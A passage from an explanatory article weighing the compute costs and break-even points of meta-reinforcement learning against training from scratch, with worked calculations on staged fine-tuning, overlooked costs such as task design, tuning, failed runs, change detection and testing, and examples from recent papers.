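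They also fine-tune in stages. With two objectives, the starting policy branches into 2 roughly specialised policies, then 4, 8 and so on until there are 101. Chen and colleagues estimate that this takes about 1/L of the usual updates, where L is the number of stages, here seven. Their own formula gives a smaller saving. The appendix of *Efficient Meta Neural Heuristic for Multi-Objective Combinatorial Optimization* counts 227 updates for every update per stage:

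2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 + 64 + 101 = 227

Fine-tuning 101 policies separately through seven stages would take 7 × 101 = 707 updates. The new method therefore needs about a third as many, not a seventh.

Both savings are relative to the 2021 meta-learner. A more relevant comparison may be with a single network that takes the preferences as an input and needs no fine-tuning. On 100 cities with two objectives, such a network reached a hypervolume of 0.6957, against 0.6969 for the meta-learner, and a user might reasonably decide that this 0.2% difference isn't worth any fine-tuning. The gap was larger, at 0.3913 against 0.4072, on a vehicle-routing problem whose two objectives had very different scales.

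### Other recent claims

Several papers from 2026 report faster training, but most of them compare one meta-learner with another. Najar and colleagues plot METTA's success against GPU-hours only for meta-learning methods. The language-based method in *From Trajectories to Instructions* takes less time per training iteration than MAML or its variant ANIL in most of the environments tested. Such speedups reduce C_meta, and N falls in proportion. But these comparisons don't include C_scratch, so the reader can't tell whether N falls from 10 to 5 or from 1,000 to 500.

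Other claims cover only C_adapt. *Meta-RL with Shared Representations Enables Fast Adaptation in Energy Systems* (2026) trains agents to control energy storage. The meta-trained agent ran about five distinct charging cycles after 15 gradient updates and about fifteen after 30. An agent that started from random weights ran roughly fifty cycles with no clear structure over the same period. This is good evidence of quick adaptation, but the 30 updates don't include the meta-training that produced the starting weights.

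The initial compute required can be very large. In *AutoLLMResearch*, Guo, Chawla and colleagues (2026) trained a language-model agent to choose settings, such as the learning rate, for training other language models. The agent practises on small training runs and then has to find good settings for large ones in a handful of attempts. To make practice fast, Guo and colleagues collected the results of more than a million GPU-hours of past runs in a table that the agent can look up within seconds.

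They describe a single large training run as taking hundreds of GPU-hours. If the agent saved its user three runs of 500 GPU-hours each, it would take about 670 projects to recover a million GPU-hours. This estimate is too high for Guo and colleagues, since some of their results came from existing public data. They have also released the table, so projects at many research groups can count toward the break-even number, which a whole field may reach easily even if it looks out of reach for one company.

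### Costs that the figures leave out

Even a careful comparison of training times omits work that a company would have to pay for. Some of this work is needed only for meta-learning, so it raises the break-even number.

Building the task distribution is often the largest item of this kind. Rachman and colleagues needed a simulator that could generate plausible supply chains at random, and Lu and colleagues needed a year of weather and household data plus a simulation of the solar panels. For the haulage firm, someone would have to decide how slippery roads can get, how far fuel prices might move and which combinations are realistic. The agent will meet changes it has not prepared for if the range is too narrow, but a range that is too wide makes meta-training longer and may produce a worse agent.

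Tuning adds to the training time. Rachman and colleagues compared 11 settings of MIRACL on the simple supply chain, with ten runs each. If each run included meta-training and fine-tuning, which together take 22 minutes, the comparison took about 40 hours. At a saving of 70 minutes per task, it would take 35 tasks to recover that time. A company would not need to repeat the whole study, but it would need to do some tuning. Comparison methods need some too. Lu and colleagues, for example, had to reduce the number of gradient updates from 20 to 1 before their base algorithm worked satisfactorily.

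Failed runs should also count toward C_meta. When Beikmohammadi and colleagues trained full MAML with 1,000 episodes per Hessian estimate, four runs in ten failed. At that rate, it takes about 1.7 runs on average to get one that works.

Other costs arise whichever method a company uses, so they cancel out of the break-even formula but reduce the percentage saved. One is detecting that something has changed. A company knows when it changes its own goals, but it may not notice a gradual change in its customers or machines. In Lu and colleagues' study, every detected shift after day 1 falls on a multiple of seven, such as day 28, 42 or 56. This suggests that their detector worked week by week, so a change could go unnoticed for several days. Fast adaptation doesn't help until the change is detected. Agents with a memory partly avoid this delay because they adjust without needing a signal that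 something has changed.

The adapted agent also needs new tests, since fine-tuning can damage skills the old agent had. To be 95% confident that an agent fails in fewer than 1% of episodes, a tester needs about 300 episodes in a row without a failure. Episodes in the supply-chain simulator last 100 steps, so testing all 21 of MIRACL's policies to that standard would take 630,000 steps, six times as many as fine-tuning them on the simple task.

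If tests and approval added an hour to each method, MIRACL's saving on the simple task would fall from 83% (14 minutes instead of 84) to 49% (74 minutes instead of 144). With real trucks, 300 trips could take weeks, so saving 70 minutes of training would hardly matter.
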